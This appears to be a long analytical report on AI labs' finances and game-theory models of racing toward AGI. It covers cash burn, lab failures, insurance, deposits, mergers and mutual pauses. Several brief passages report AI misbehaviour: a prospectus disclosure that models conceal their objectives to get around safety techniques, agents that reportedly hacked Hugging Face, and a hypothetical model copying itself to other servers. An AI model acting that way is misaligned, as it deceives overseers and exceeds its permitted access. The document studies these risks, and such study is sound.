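OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so these figures come from leaks. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, about 80% above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts annualised revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November,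 about 20% below what the company expected. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target and its valuation.

A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last nearly three years at its 2026 burn rate. The forecasts behind that rate are ambitious. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, says OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. If revenue came in 20% below that and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $61 billion that year instead of $40 billion.

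Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, had operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), nearly as much as OpenAI expects to burn in the whole year. Alphabet's commitments are even larger than Anthropic's, at $1.08 trillion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), but it has far more revenue to meet them.

| | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Operating result | Future commitments | Commitments in years of revenue |
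|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $895 billion | 13 |
| OpenAI | about $10 billion | −$13.5 billion | about $750 billion | 19 |
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | +$40.6 billion | $1,080 billion | 2 |

The last column shows the commitments divided by four times the quarter's revenue. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the labs' revenue is growing quickly and the contracts run for different lengths. OpenAI's $750 billion is also an estimate the company made earlier in the year of what its computing deals will cost up to 2030.

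Even Alphabet is spending more cash than its business brings in. It put $51.4 billion into data centres and other long-lived assets in the quarter, which left its free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion, and in June it raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares. Its shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it published the quarter's results. Investors can therefore put pressure on the managers who fund Google DeepMind, although they are nowhere near able to bankrupt the company.

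None of the three looks like the desperate lab in the example. A lab would have to lose a large share of its customers, or its access to new investment, before its owners had so little left to lose. But managers start worrying about money before it runs out. A lab that needs to sell shares next year has to look successful this year, and Mills reports that labs preparing to go public face pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations.

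Anthropic's listing both eases and adds to this pressure. The cash from the sale makes insolvency less likely, because shareholders can sell their shares to each other but can't ask the company for their money back. But Anthropic now has to publish results every quarter, and investors might find it hard to tell a launch delayed for safety from one delayed because the model was poor. On December 4 its shares were 45% above the offer price, so it could probably raise more money easily. OpenAI, which has not yet listed, has more reason to fear a bad quarter.

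According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. In the November amendment, the company added that it might soon reach its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which Rijo says would trigger extra safety rules. A lab's promise to follow such rules may be least reliable when it is running out of money, because the rules are then hardest to follow.

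### What happens when a lab fails

When AI labs have failed so far, larger companies have hired their staff and licensed their technology. Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its technology. Three months later Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, which was building AI agents, and licensed Adept's technology. Adept said its original plan would have required spending a lot of its attention on raising money.

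Neither company's collapse took its researchers out of the field, so whether a lab's failure makes the world safer depends largely on who takes over its work. Mustafa Suleyman, one of Inflection's founders, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI and in November 2025 announced a team there to work towards superintelligence. If Inflection's work was dangerous, the danger moved to a company with far more computing power. But Microsoft also has much more to lose in a lawsuit than Inflection had, which may make it more careful. In Texas, the oil fields became cleaner when larger companies took over production.

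Researchers who expect Microsoft or Amazon to hire them if their lab fails also have less reason to take a desperate risk to save it. That prospect is less comforting to founders who believe their own lab is the only safe one, because they would see its absorption as a defeat for safety too.

Anthropic or OpenAI would be much harder to absorb. A buyer might want the staff and the models but not hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts, and the suppliers would be left with unwanted chips. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% on the day the news about OpenAI's revenue spread. A government might therefore rescue a large lab to protect the rest of the economy. Trout explains that governments can't credibly promise not to bail out a critical industry, and that a company that expects a rescue has less reason to avoid needing one, a problem economists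 call charity hazard.

### How money can also increase the danger

Economists distinguish how carefully someone does a dangerous thing from how much of it they do. A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving fewer miles. The studies of airlines and injuries suggest that a shortage of money reduces care. In AI it also reduces the amount of dangerous activity, because a lab without money can't buy the chips for the largest models.

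Suppose a rich lab trains ten very large models a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and a poor lab trains two, each with a 0.3% chance. Each of the poor lab's models is three times as risky, but its total risk is about 0.6% a year, compared with 1% for the rich lab. If the rich lab were poorer, it might take less care over each model but train fewer of them, and so be less dangerous overall. Alphabet's wealth could therefore make Google DeepMind both the lab best able to afford caution and one of the labs best able to race. Gerut reports that Alphabet expects its capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027.

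Financial trouble might even make a lab more eager for a rule that slows every lab down, because they could all then spend less on computing power. This is why some critics suspect a financial motive when labs ask for such a rule.

### Ordinary accidents and rare catastrophes

Customers can punish a lab's carelessness if it affects them. A bank that buys an AI coding agent wants one that won't delete its records, and will pay more for such an agent or switch to a competitor that offers one. Competition can therefore make products safer, and a lab short of money may have a particularly strong reason to keep its customers happy.

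Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders, and frequent small accidents from rare ones that cause more than $100 million in damage. Bad advice from a chatbot is a small accident that hurts a customer. At the other extreme, a model still in testing might copy itself to other servers and commit serious cybercrimes. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did something close to this. In such cases, no customer is involved who could take their business elsewhere.

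Competition doesn't reliably lead companies to spend the right amount on safety, even when accidents harm their own customers. In the models that Trout reviews, companies selling similar products may compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it, but they spend too little when buyers can't tell which product is safer. Competition can also discourage safety research. A safety technique costs about the same to develop whether a lab has ten million users or a hundred million, so when more labs divide the market, each has fewer users over whom to spread the cost. If competitors can copy the technique, each lab may prefer to let another pay for it.

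The market hardly rewards labs for guarding against catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Managers are unlikely to learn much from experience either. A lab with a 1% chance of disaster each year will probably get through a decade without one, so managers who cut the safety budget will usually appear to have been right. Evidence from pollution, which also harms outsiders, doesn't settle whether competition makes companies less careful. An early study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

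Trout proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. Such an insurer would have no stake in which lab won the race, only in how much damage the labs might do. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year. The precaution that halved the danger would cut the premium to $5 billion, so the company would have a financial reason to pay $2 billion for it.

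That depends on an insurer being able to measure the danger and pay the claim. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, accepts that the market won't produce this kind of insurance without government help, and Anthropic's warning about insurers' capacity applies here too. No premium could reflect the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurance could reduce that risk only indirectly, if the precautions that prevent a trillion-dollar accident also help prevent extinction.

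## How a prize for coming first changes spending on safety

A lab with no debts and plenty of cash still has to divide its chips and researchers between getting ahead and making its AI models safe. If the first lab to reach AGI gains much more than the second, every month of safety work lowers a lab's chance of winning. Economists and philosophers have studied this choice with models in which each competitor chooses its balance of speed and safety once and can't change it during the race.

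### How much safety a team gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, or skill at building AI, between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu), and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.75, the AI has a 75% chance of working and a 25% chance of causing a disaster.

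A team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution. That seldom changes who wins when µ is 10, but when µ is 0.1, teams differ so little in skill that the winner depends almost entirely on their precautions.

Enmity is how much a team minds losing to another team. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

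Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, µ is 1.5, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with complete safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points, which is an expected gain of about 0.67% of the value of a successful AI. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which is an expected loss of 0.5% of that value. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams lower their safety.

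As the teams keep cutting safety, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.75, the gain from another small cut has shrunk to 0.5%, the same as the loss, so the teams stop. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 25%.

In general, the teams settle at a safety level of µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), capped at 1. With five teams, the level in this example falls to 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Safety falls because a team that wins only a fifth of the time seldom suffers from its own carelessness, while a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning by as much as it did with fewer teams.

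### What the teams know about each other

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. A team that knows its own capability takes more precautions the more capable it is. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability.

If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a leader 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the second team could win by taking almost no precautions. A leader a full point ahead can be completely safe. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.5.

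| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.2 | 0% | 21% | 13% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.2 | 0% | 31% | 28% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised the researchers. But when enmity is low, teams that know their own capability are safer if they also know their rivals'. An enmity of 0.2 roughly describes the hypothetical leader who valued coming first a fifth as much as staying alive. Frontier labs can test each other's models, so the last column is probably closest to their situation.

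Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. When enmity is 0.5, µ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In that model, a team gives up points when it takes precautions, and no one spends money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give firms a limited budget. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes "doom" less likely but delays AGI. They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

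A simplified race with invented numbers shows why. Several equal firms share 100 units of resources. A firm's chance of arriving first is its share of all the spending on speed. If it arrives first, the chance of doom is the fraction of its own resources that it spent on speed. The winner gains 100 and the losers gain nothing if all goes well, but every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. The firms don't mind how long they wait.

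| Firms | Units spent on speed | Chance of doom | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29 | 29% | −14 |

If one of two equal firms spends 1% more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5%, because its own spending is already half the total. With five equal firms, the rise is about 0.8%. Small firms therefore gain proportionally more from extra speed, and in equilibrium they accept more danger to get it.

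The last column turns negative when there are more than three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number in their model, above which firms race even though they expect to be worse off if AGI is built. In the simplified race with four firms, all four would be better off if nobody built it. But if one drops out, the other three carry on with a 25% chance of doom, so the firm that left expects to lose 25 instead of 9. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. Doom would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

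This could explain why some lab leaders keep building AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told the school that firms may support industry-wide rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Even a lab that cares only about itself should want a rule that stops every lab if it is above the critical number.

### When richer firms are safer

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes doom less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number, but more likely when there are more firms than that.

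Impatience can produce this result. When there are few firms, they look forward to AGI, and a poor firm skimps on safety because it doesn't want to wait years for it. A richer firm will reach AGI soon anyway, so it is more willing to be careful. When there are many firms, they dread AGI and want to delay it. With more resources, they will reach it sooner whatever they do, so holding back delays it by less, and each firm holds back less.

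Suppose the firms in the simplified race discount the future by 5% a year, and a firm that put everything into speed would have a 10% chance a year of reaching AGI. If every firm's resources then grow fivefold, the chance of doom falls from 23% to 21% with two firms, stays at 25% with three, and rises from 27% to 28% with five. These changes are small, and real ones could be much larger or smaller. But because more resources could make labs more careful in an industry of two and less careful in an industry of five, it is hard to say in advance whether a limit on computing power would make a race safer.

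### When the most reckless competitor sets the danger

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point it kills everyone. If no player crosses that point, they all end up with a working technology and compete for a prize.

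The danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A more careful player competes less effectively without making anyone safer, so it loosens its own restrictions to match. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level set by whichever of them most wants to win. This can happen even when they all agree on the danger, unlike the earlier problem, in which the least worried lab decides for everyone.

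In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and a technology that is 1% more powerful has about 35% better odds against a rival. In the safest equilibria, the chance of catastrophe is then 42% with two players and 32% with five. The risk is lower with five players because a slightly more powerful technology is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a catastrophe would kill the player who builds it in either case. Complete recklessness is always another equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by being careful when everyone else is reckless.

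The models' results differ because they cover different dangers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm's carelessness can cause doom only if that firm arrives first. In Polborn's model, all the players face the same unknown limit, so a fifth player who is no more reckless than the other four adds no danger. Polborn's result is therefore more relevant to dangers that come from an AI model's scale. If the danger comes from careless work inside each lab, five labs would probably be more dangerous than two.

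### If there is no single finishing line

*Racing to the Precipice* and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* both treat AGI as a single milestone that one competitor reaches first. But labs release a series of models, and can learn from what happens to other labs' releases. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study two firms that can each deploy an AI product now or test it privately first. Deployment reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't.

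The firm that deploys first gets a larger market share, so two competing firms may both rush, although they would make more money together by waiting. But if their products are very similar, one firm's launch also shows whether the other's product is safe. When private testing is unreliable, each firm may then wait for the other to launch first. Choi and colleagues show that this can lead to too little early deployment, even by the standard of the two firms' joint profits.

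Competition doesn't always make labs move faster when there is no single prize for coming first. This matters most for products that a lab can recall, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. A model that has already copied itself to other servers is much harder to withdraw.

A model of a one-shot race also can't include firms' responses to what their rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma partly for this reason, since racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that react to each other over time. When neither firm is ahead, both can pause as long as their capabilities are not too far ahead of safety.

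### If second place pays well

In the simplified race, the losers got nothing. If they instead get 50 when all goes well, half as much as the winner, the chance of doom with five firms falls from 29% to 17%, and every firm now expects to gain from AGI. That remains true however many firms join, so there is no longer a critical number above which firms race towards something they expect to harm them. Adding firms still increases the danger, but by less than before.

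Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar pattern in a model where a catastrophe at any lab destroys all of them. In the baseline scenario, which is not a forecast, three racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 49% if the prize depends half as strongly on arriving early, and to 12% if arriving early makes no difference to who gets the prize.

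The size of the prize is uncertain. Vipra and Korinek (2024) expect the market for the most capable models to concentrate in a few companies, because large developers can spread their costs over more customers and uses, but they expect strong competition among models behind the frontier. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* is more doubtful that the labs will keep the profits, and predicts that much of the money will go to hardware suppliers and businesses that use the models. The labs' recent revenues are consistent with a market that has room for at least two labs.

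But labs act on the prize they expect, and this year's revenue won't reassure a leader who believes that the first AGI will determine who runs the world. Hostility toward a rival, such as Musk's reported fear of Google, can also make coming first matter a lot even when the financial reward for it is small.

### If safety work doesn't slow a lab down

In all these models, a competitor has to give up speed or power to be safer. That assumption is too simple for the kinds of safety that customers pay for, and Trout points out that safety spending is often hard to separate from spending on a better product. RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that managing AI risk well could become a competitive advantage as damaging incidents become more common.

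If safety helps a lab win, a larger prize makes the lab spend more on it, which reverses the main conclusion of these models. Safety plausibly helps a lab win when it prevents failures that customers notice, but this is much less plausible for testing whether an AI system could help build a biological weapon. Trout cites stories of leading firms rushing such tests as evidence that these firms neglect catastrophic risks.

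Labs can also take the resources for safety from serving customers instead of from research. In Gan's model, each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety and research on more capable models. If a rule makes every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, the labs respond by raising the share for research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the faster research cancels part of the benefit of the extra safety work. Real labs couldn't cut the share for customers nearly so far, because they need the revenue, which Gan's model leaves out.

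### If each new lab brings its own resources

When Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold total resources fixed, a new firm takes its resources from the others. This may be roughly true in the short run, because chip makers can produce only so many of the best chips. It is less true of money, since Alphabet's advertising profits wouldn't go to Anthropic or OpenAI if Google DeepMind closed.

If labs don't share a fixed pool of resources, a new lab doesn't have to leave its rivals with less to spend on safety, but it can still raise the danger in other ways. In Gan's calculations, each lab has its own computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger instead, the reward for speed is greatest with three labs and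 then declines, so labs may slow down as others join. The total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs, because more labs are doing dangerous work.

### Commitments, public labs and mergers

UChicago Harris reports that a firm in the new model can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors then slow down too. In the two-firm version of the simplified race, each firm normally puts 20% of its resources into speed. If one firm commits to 10%, the other's best response is to cut back to about 15%. The chance of doom falls from 20% to 13%, and the careful firm's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22. Its rival's expected payoff rises from 20 to 38, so each firm would rather the other commit.

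A careful firm's promise to slow down works only if its rival believes it, because the firm would gain by secretly speeding up again. The promise may also fail to slow rivals. Near the starting point of Gan's model, a small amount of restraint by one lab doesn't change what its rivals do. If the prize were smaller relative to what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, the rivals would speed up in response.

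A government could also start a cautious lab of its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this sometimes improves welfare, by providing a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care. If a public lab replaces one of three firms in the simplified race and puts only 10% of its resources into speed, the two remaining firms reduce their own share from 25% to 22%, and the chance of doom falls from 25% to about 20%. But if the public lab joins a race between two private firms, those firms become slightly more reckless, and the overall danger hardly changes. The public lab would also have to stay cautious when it was losing, which the government that had paid for it might find difficult to accept.

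Mergers are the most direct remedy for having too many competitors. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations, and building trust so that losing matters less. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. A merger that leaves two rivals could still be a mistake, though, because two is the most dangerous number in Polborn's model, where one developer is safer than two or five.

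*Should there be just one western AGI project* predicts that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers and might protect better against theft, since there would be fewer places to guard. But the United States might then develop AI faster or slower, and China might speed up in response. Merging the American labs would do little for safety if it only replaced a race between companies with a race between the United States and China.

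The larger objection is that whoever controlled the only project might have enormous power. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. The paper's figures are largely gut estimates and don't isolate the effect of mergers. Routes involving a company's leader alone account for only about 8 percentage points, because governments can usually stop a company that is becoming too powerful. One of the two largest routes is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, which a merger under government control could make easier.

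Concentration could also make safety work worse. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that scientists may soon need permission from a few people in a small number of secretive companies to work at the frontier. Fewer outsiders could then find those companies' mistakes. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously but says they shouldn't become a cover for entrenching American labs.

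Consolidating AI development into fewer labs lowers the risk of a careless race but raises the risk that a few people gain too much power. A common rule on how fast labs may develop AI could reduce the pressure to race without leaving one organisation in charge, but someone would have to enforce it on every lab, including those in China.

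## Whether the threat of a shared catastrophe holds rivals back

Many strategists credit the fear of devastating retaliation with preventing a war between the superpowers during the Cold War. An AI catastrophe would also harm every competitor, so fear might lead rivals to hold back even without an enforced rule. Economists and game theorists have modeled this possibility, with different results. In one model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a competitor deploys its AI. In others, a large enough danger makes it possible for rivals to slow down together, but seldom guarantees that they will.

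### When the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two players, such as the United States and China, that can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays the cost and, if the AI works as intended, collects nearly all of its value. If the AI is misaligned, both players suffer the same loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying an AI costs $200 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of working, and a failure would cost each player $10 trillion. A working AI is worth $2 trillion to the player that deploys it and nothing to the other. A player that deploys first can expect to gain $1.6 trillion, suffer $2 trillion of harm and pay $200 billion, for an average loss of $600 billion. If it lets its rival deploy instead, it faces the same expected harm with no chance of the gain, and loses $2 trillion on average. It therefore deploys,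 although both players would be better off if neither did.

If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the expected loss would be $2.6 trillion from going first and $4 trillion from letting the rival go first. Going first would still be better by $1.4 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is the same whichever player deploys, so it doesn't affect the difference between the two choices. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

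Tan defines two thresholds for the value of the AI. Above the preemption threshold, a player would rather deploy than let its rival deploy. Above the survival threshold, it would also rather deploy than have nobody deploy. The preemption threshold is I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π) and the survival threshold is (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π), where I is the cost of deploying, π is the chance that the AI works, D is each player's loss if it fails, and S is the second player's share of the AI's value. Only the survival threshold depends on D.

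In the example, the preemption threshold is $250 billion and the survival threshold is $2.75 trillion. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because players there deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. Doubling the size of the catastrophe raises the survival threshold to $5.25 trillion but doesn't change the preemption threshold, which widens the region. Even with the original catastrophe, a planner acting for both players would wait until the AI was worth $5.25 trillion, because the planner would count the harm to both.

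In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from AGI competition because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. The destruction a war would cause therefore counts only against attacking, and the more severe it would be, the higher the threshold for a first strike. Holding back from deploying AGI doesn't protect a player in this way if its rival deploys.

Tan's model also assigns a dollar value to the belief that one's own lab is the safest. If a player gives its own AI an 80% chance of working and its rival's a 70% chance, letting the rival go first adds ten percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion loss. Preventing that is worth $1 trillion, which Tan calls the saviour premium. In this example, the premium is large enough that the player would deploy even an AI with no economic value. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who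 most fear a disaster may be in the greatest hurry to deploy. People who trust a rival's safety work more than their own seldom start AI labs, but by the same formula, a player with that belief would become more cautious as the catastrophe got worse.

Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would mainly persuade the players that a failure would be very damaging. This is slightly too strong, because a disaster might also make them think their own AI is less likely to work. In the example, lowering that likelihood from 80% to 50% raises the preemption threshold from $250 billion to $400 billion, which is still far below the $2 trillion the AI is worth.

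### Deposits, shared prizes and inspections

If the loss cancels out because both players bear it, one remedy is to penalize only the deployer. Tan proposes that a regulator take a large deposit before deployment and keep it if the developer launches without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows.

Tan's formula is simpler than the proposal and counts the deposit as lost only when the AI fails. With this formula, a $10 trillion deposit would raise the preemption threshold in the example to the survival threshold. A $20 trillion deposit, twice each player's loss, would raise it to the planner's level. Tan accepts that no company or country could post such a sum. A $1 trillion deposit would help only a little, raising the threshold from $250 billion to $500 billion. Tan therefore considers deposits most useful against disasters that people would survive.

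The other remedy is to guarantee the second player part of the prize, perhaps through a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits from AGI. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the second player gets about 48% of the value. Smaller shares are much less effective. With 40%, the preemption threshold is only $1.25 trillion, while the survival threshold is about $4.6 trillion. A worse catastrophe requires a more equal split, up to half each.

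Inspections could help too, as long as AGI is some way off. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has no need to rush. But a player that learns from an inspection that its rival is about to finish might launch an unsafe system rather than lose. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that all these remedies need an authority that can compel the players, and no global one exists. Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker instead. It would arrange deals in which labs share computing power and data, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the fees on alignment research. Labs might join because the deals are profitable, but the deals would also speed up AI development. The plan fails if the research it funds makes AI more capable as well as safer, as alignment research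 often does.

### If the rival might hold back too

Tan assumes that the rival will deploy. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), treats the rival's behaviour as a choice. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate. Accelerating improves a country's chance of developing AGI first, but if either country accelerates, both bear an expected harm, c.

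Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that gets it first and 40 to the other. Each country can accelerate or keep to the normal pace. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to get AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other has a 30% chance of getting there first. The table shows the expected value for a country.

| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
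| Country keeps to the normal pace | 70 | 58 − c |
| Country accelerates | 82 − c | 70 − c |

If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country gains by accelerating only when c is less than 12, which is the increase in its chance of winning (0.2) times the difference between first and second place (60). When c is below 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When c is above 12, neither wants to accelerate first, so a large enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint an equilibrium.

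If the rival accelerates, however, the country gets 58 − c by holding back and 70 − c by accelerating too. The harm cancels, as in Tan's model, so accelerating is better by 12 however large c is. If c is 50, the countries get 70 each if both hold back and 20 each if both accelerate, but a country that holds back alone gets 8. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Holding back together and accelerating together are both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what they expect of each other.

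The two analyses therefore agree on how a player should respond to a rival that is certain to press ahead, but not on whether the player should assume the rival will. Tan argues that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once it has begun, players should assume their rival is accelerating. Many people in the industry talk this way. But a lab chooses its speed again with every new model, so a race that has started can still slow down if the labs' expectations change.

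Statements by the labs' leaders don't settle whether the threat of a shared catastrophe holds them back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Players in either kind of game could sincerely support a pause that everyone joined, but they would differ in whether they kept to it when they had a chance to cheat.

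*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to countries of unequal strength competing to build superintelligence. In its model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing to the other country. If it is bad enough, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. If it is less bad, they may need trust to pause, or the leader may pause while the weaker country races to catch up.

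A mutual pause is easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or when there is doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited today but growing, because more people now regard the danger as serious. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe.

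### Two firms that can react to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed, g, below full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety work has made manageable. Once it goes beyond that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

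A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β.

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, with time measured in years. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace, moving at the same speed as safety, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no danger. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth but exposes them to the hazard. If the hazard is constant and at least 5% a year, pacing is at least as good for both.

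Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits and λ (lambda) the constant hazard. For firms that start level with each other and with safety, pacing is worth current profits divided by (r − g(α − β)), and racing is worth current profits divided by (r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year, whatever the discount rate.

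Above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms always to race. With these numbers, that cutoff is 15% a year.

| Constant hazard per year | Can both firms racing be an equilibrium? | Can both firms pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Yes | No |
| 5% to 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 15% | No | Yes |

Racing can persist in the middle range because a firm loses much more growth by slowing alone than by slowing together with its rival. A firm that slows from full speed to the pace of safety loses 15 percentage points of growth if its rival keeps racing, but only 5 if the rival slows too, because the rival then takes less of its business. When the firms are level, slowing alone doesn't reduce the danger either, because the rival moves ahead and creates the same hazard. A firm with a lead can remove the danger by slowing, but only until its rival catches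 up, and this is worth the lost growth only if the hazard is above 15%.

Without any outside authority to enforce it, the firms can keep each other pacing in the middle range by threatening to race. Each firm paces as long as the other always has, but if either stops pacing, both race forever.

The firms won't wait indefinitely for safety to catch up, because the danger continues while they pause. With a 10% hazard and a 20% discount rate, evenly matched firms will wait up to about 2.3 years. If safety needs longer than that, they race. Labs that go too fast for a few years could therefore leave safety so far behind that they will no longer wait for it, even if they once would have.

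The model's firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Even when racing carries a 4% chance of disaster each year, or about one in three over ten years, they can't sustain pacing. In Jones's simplest example, a planner acting for humanity switches the AI off when the danger reaches 2% a year. Firms would find it easier to pace if their owners also valued their own lives or anyone else's.

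### Progress that rivals cannot see

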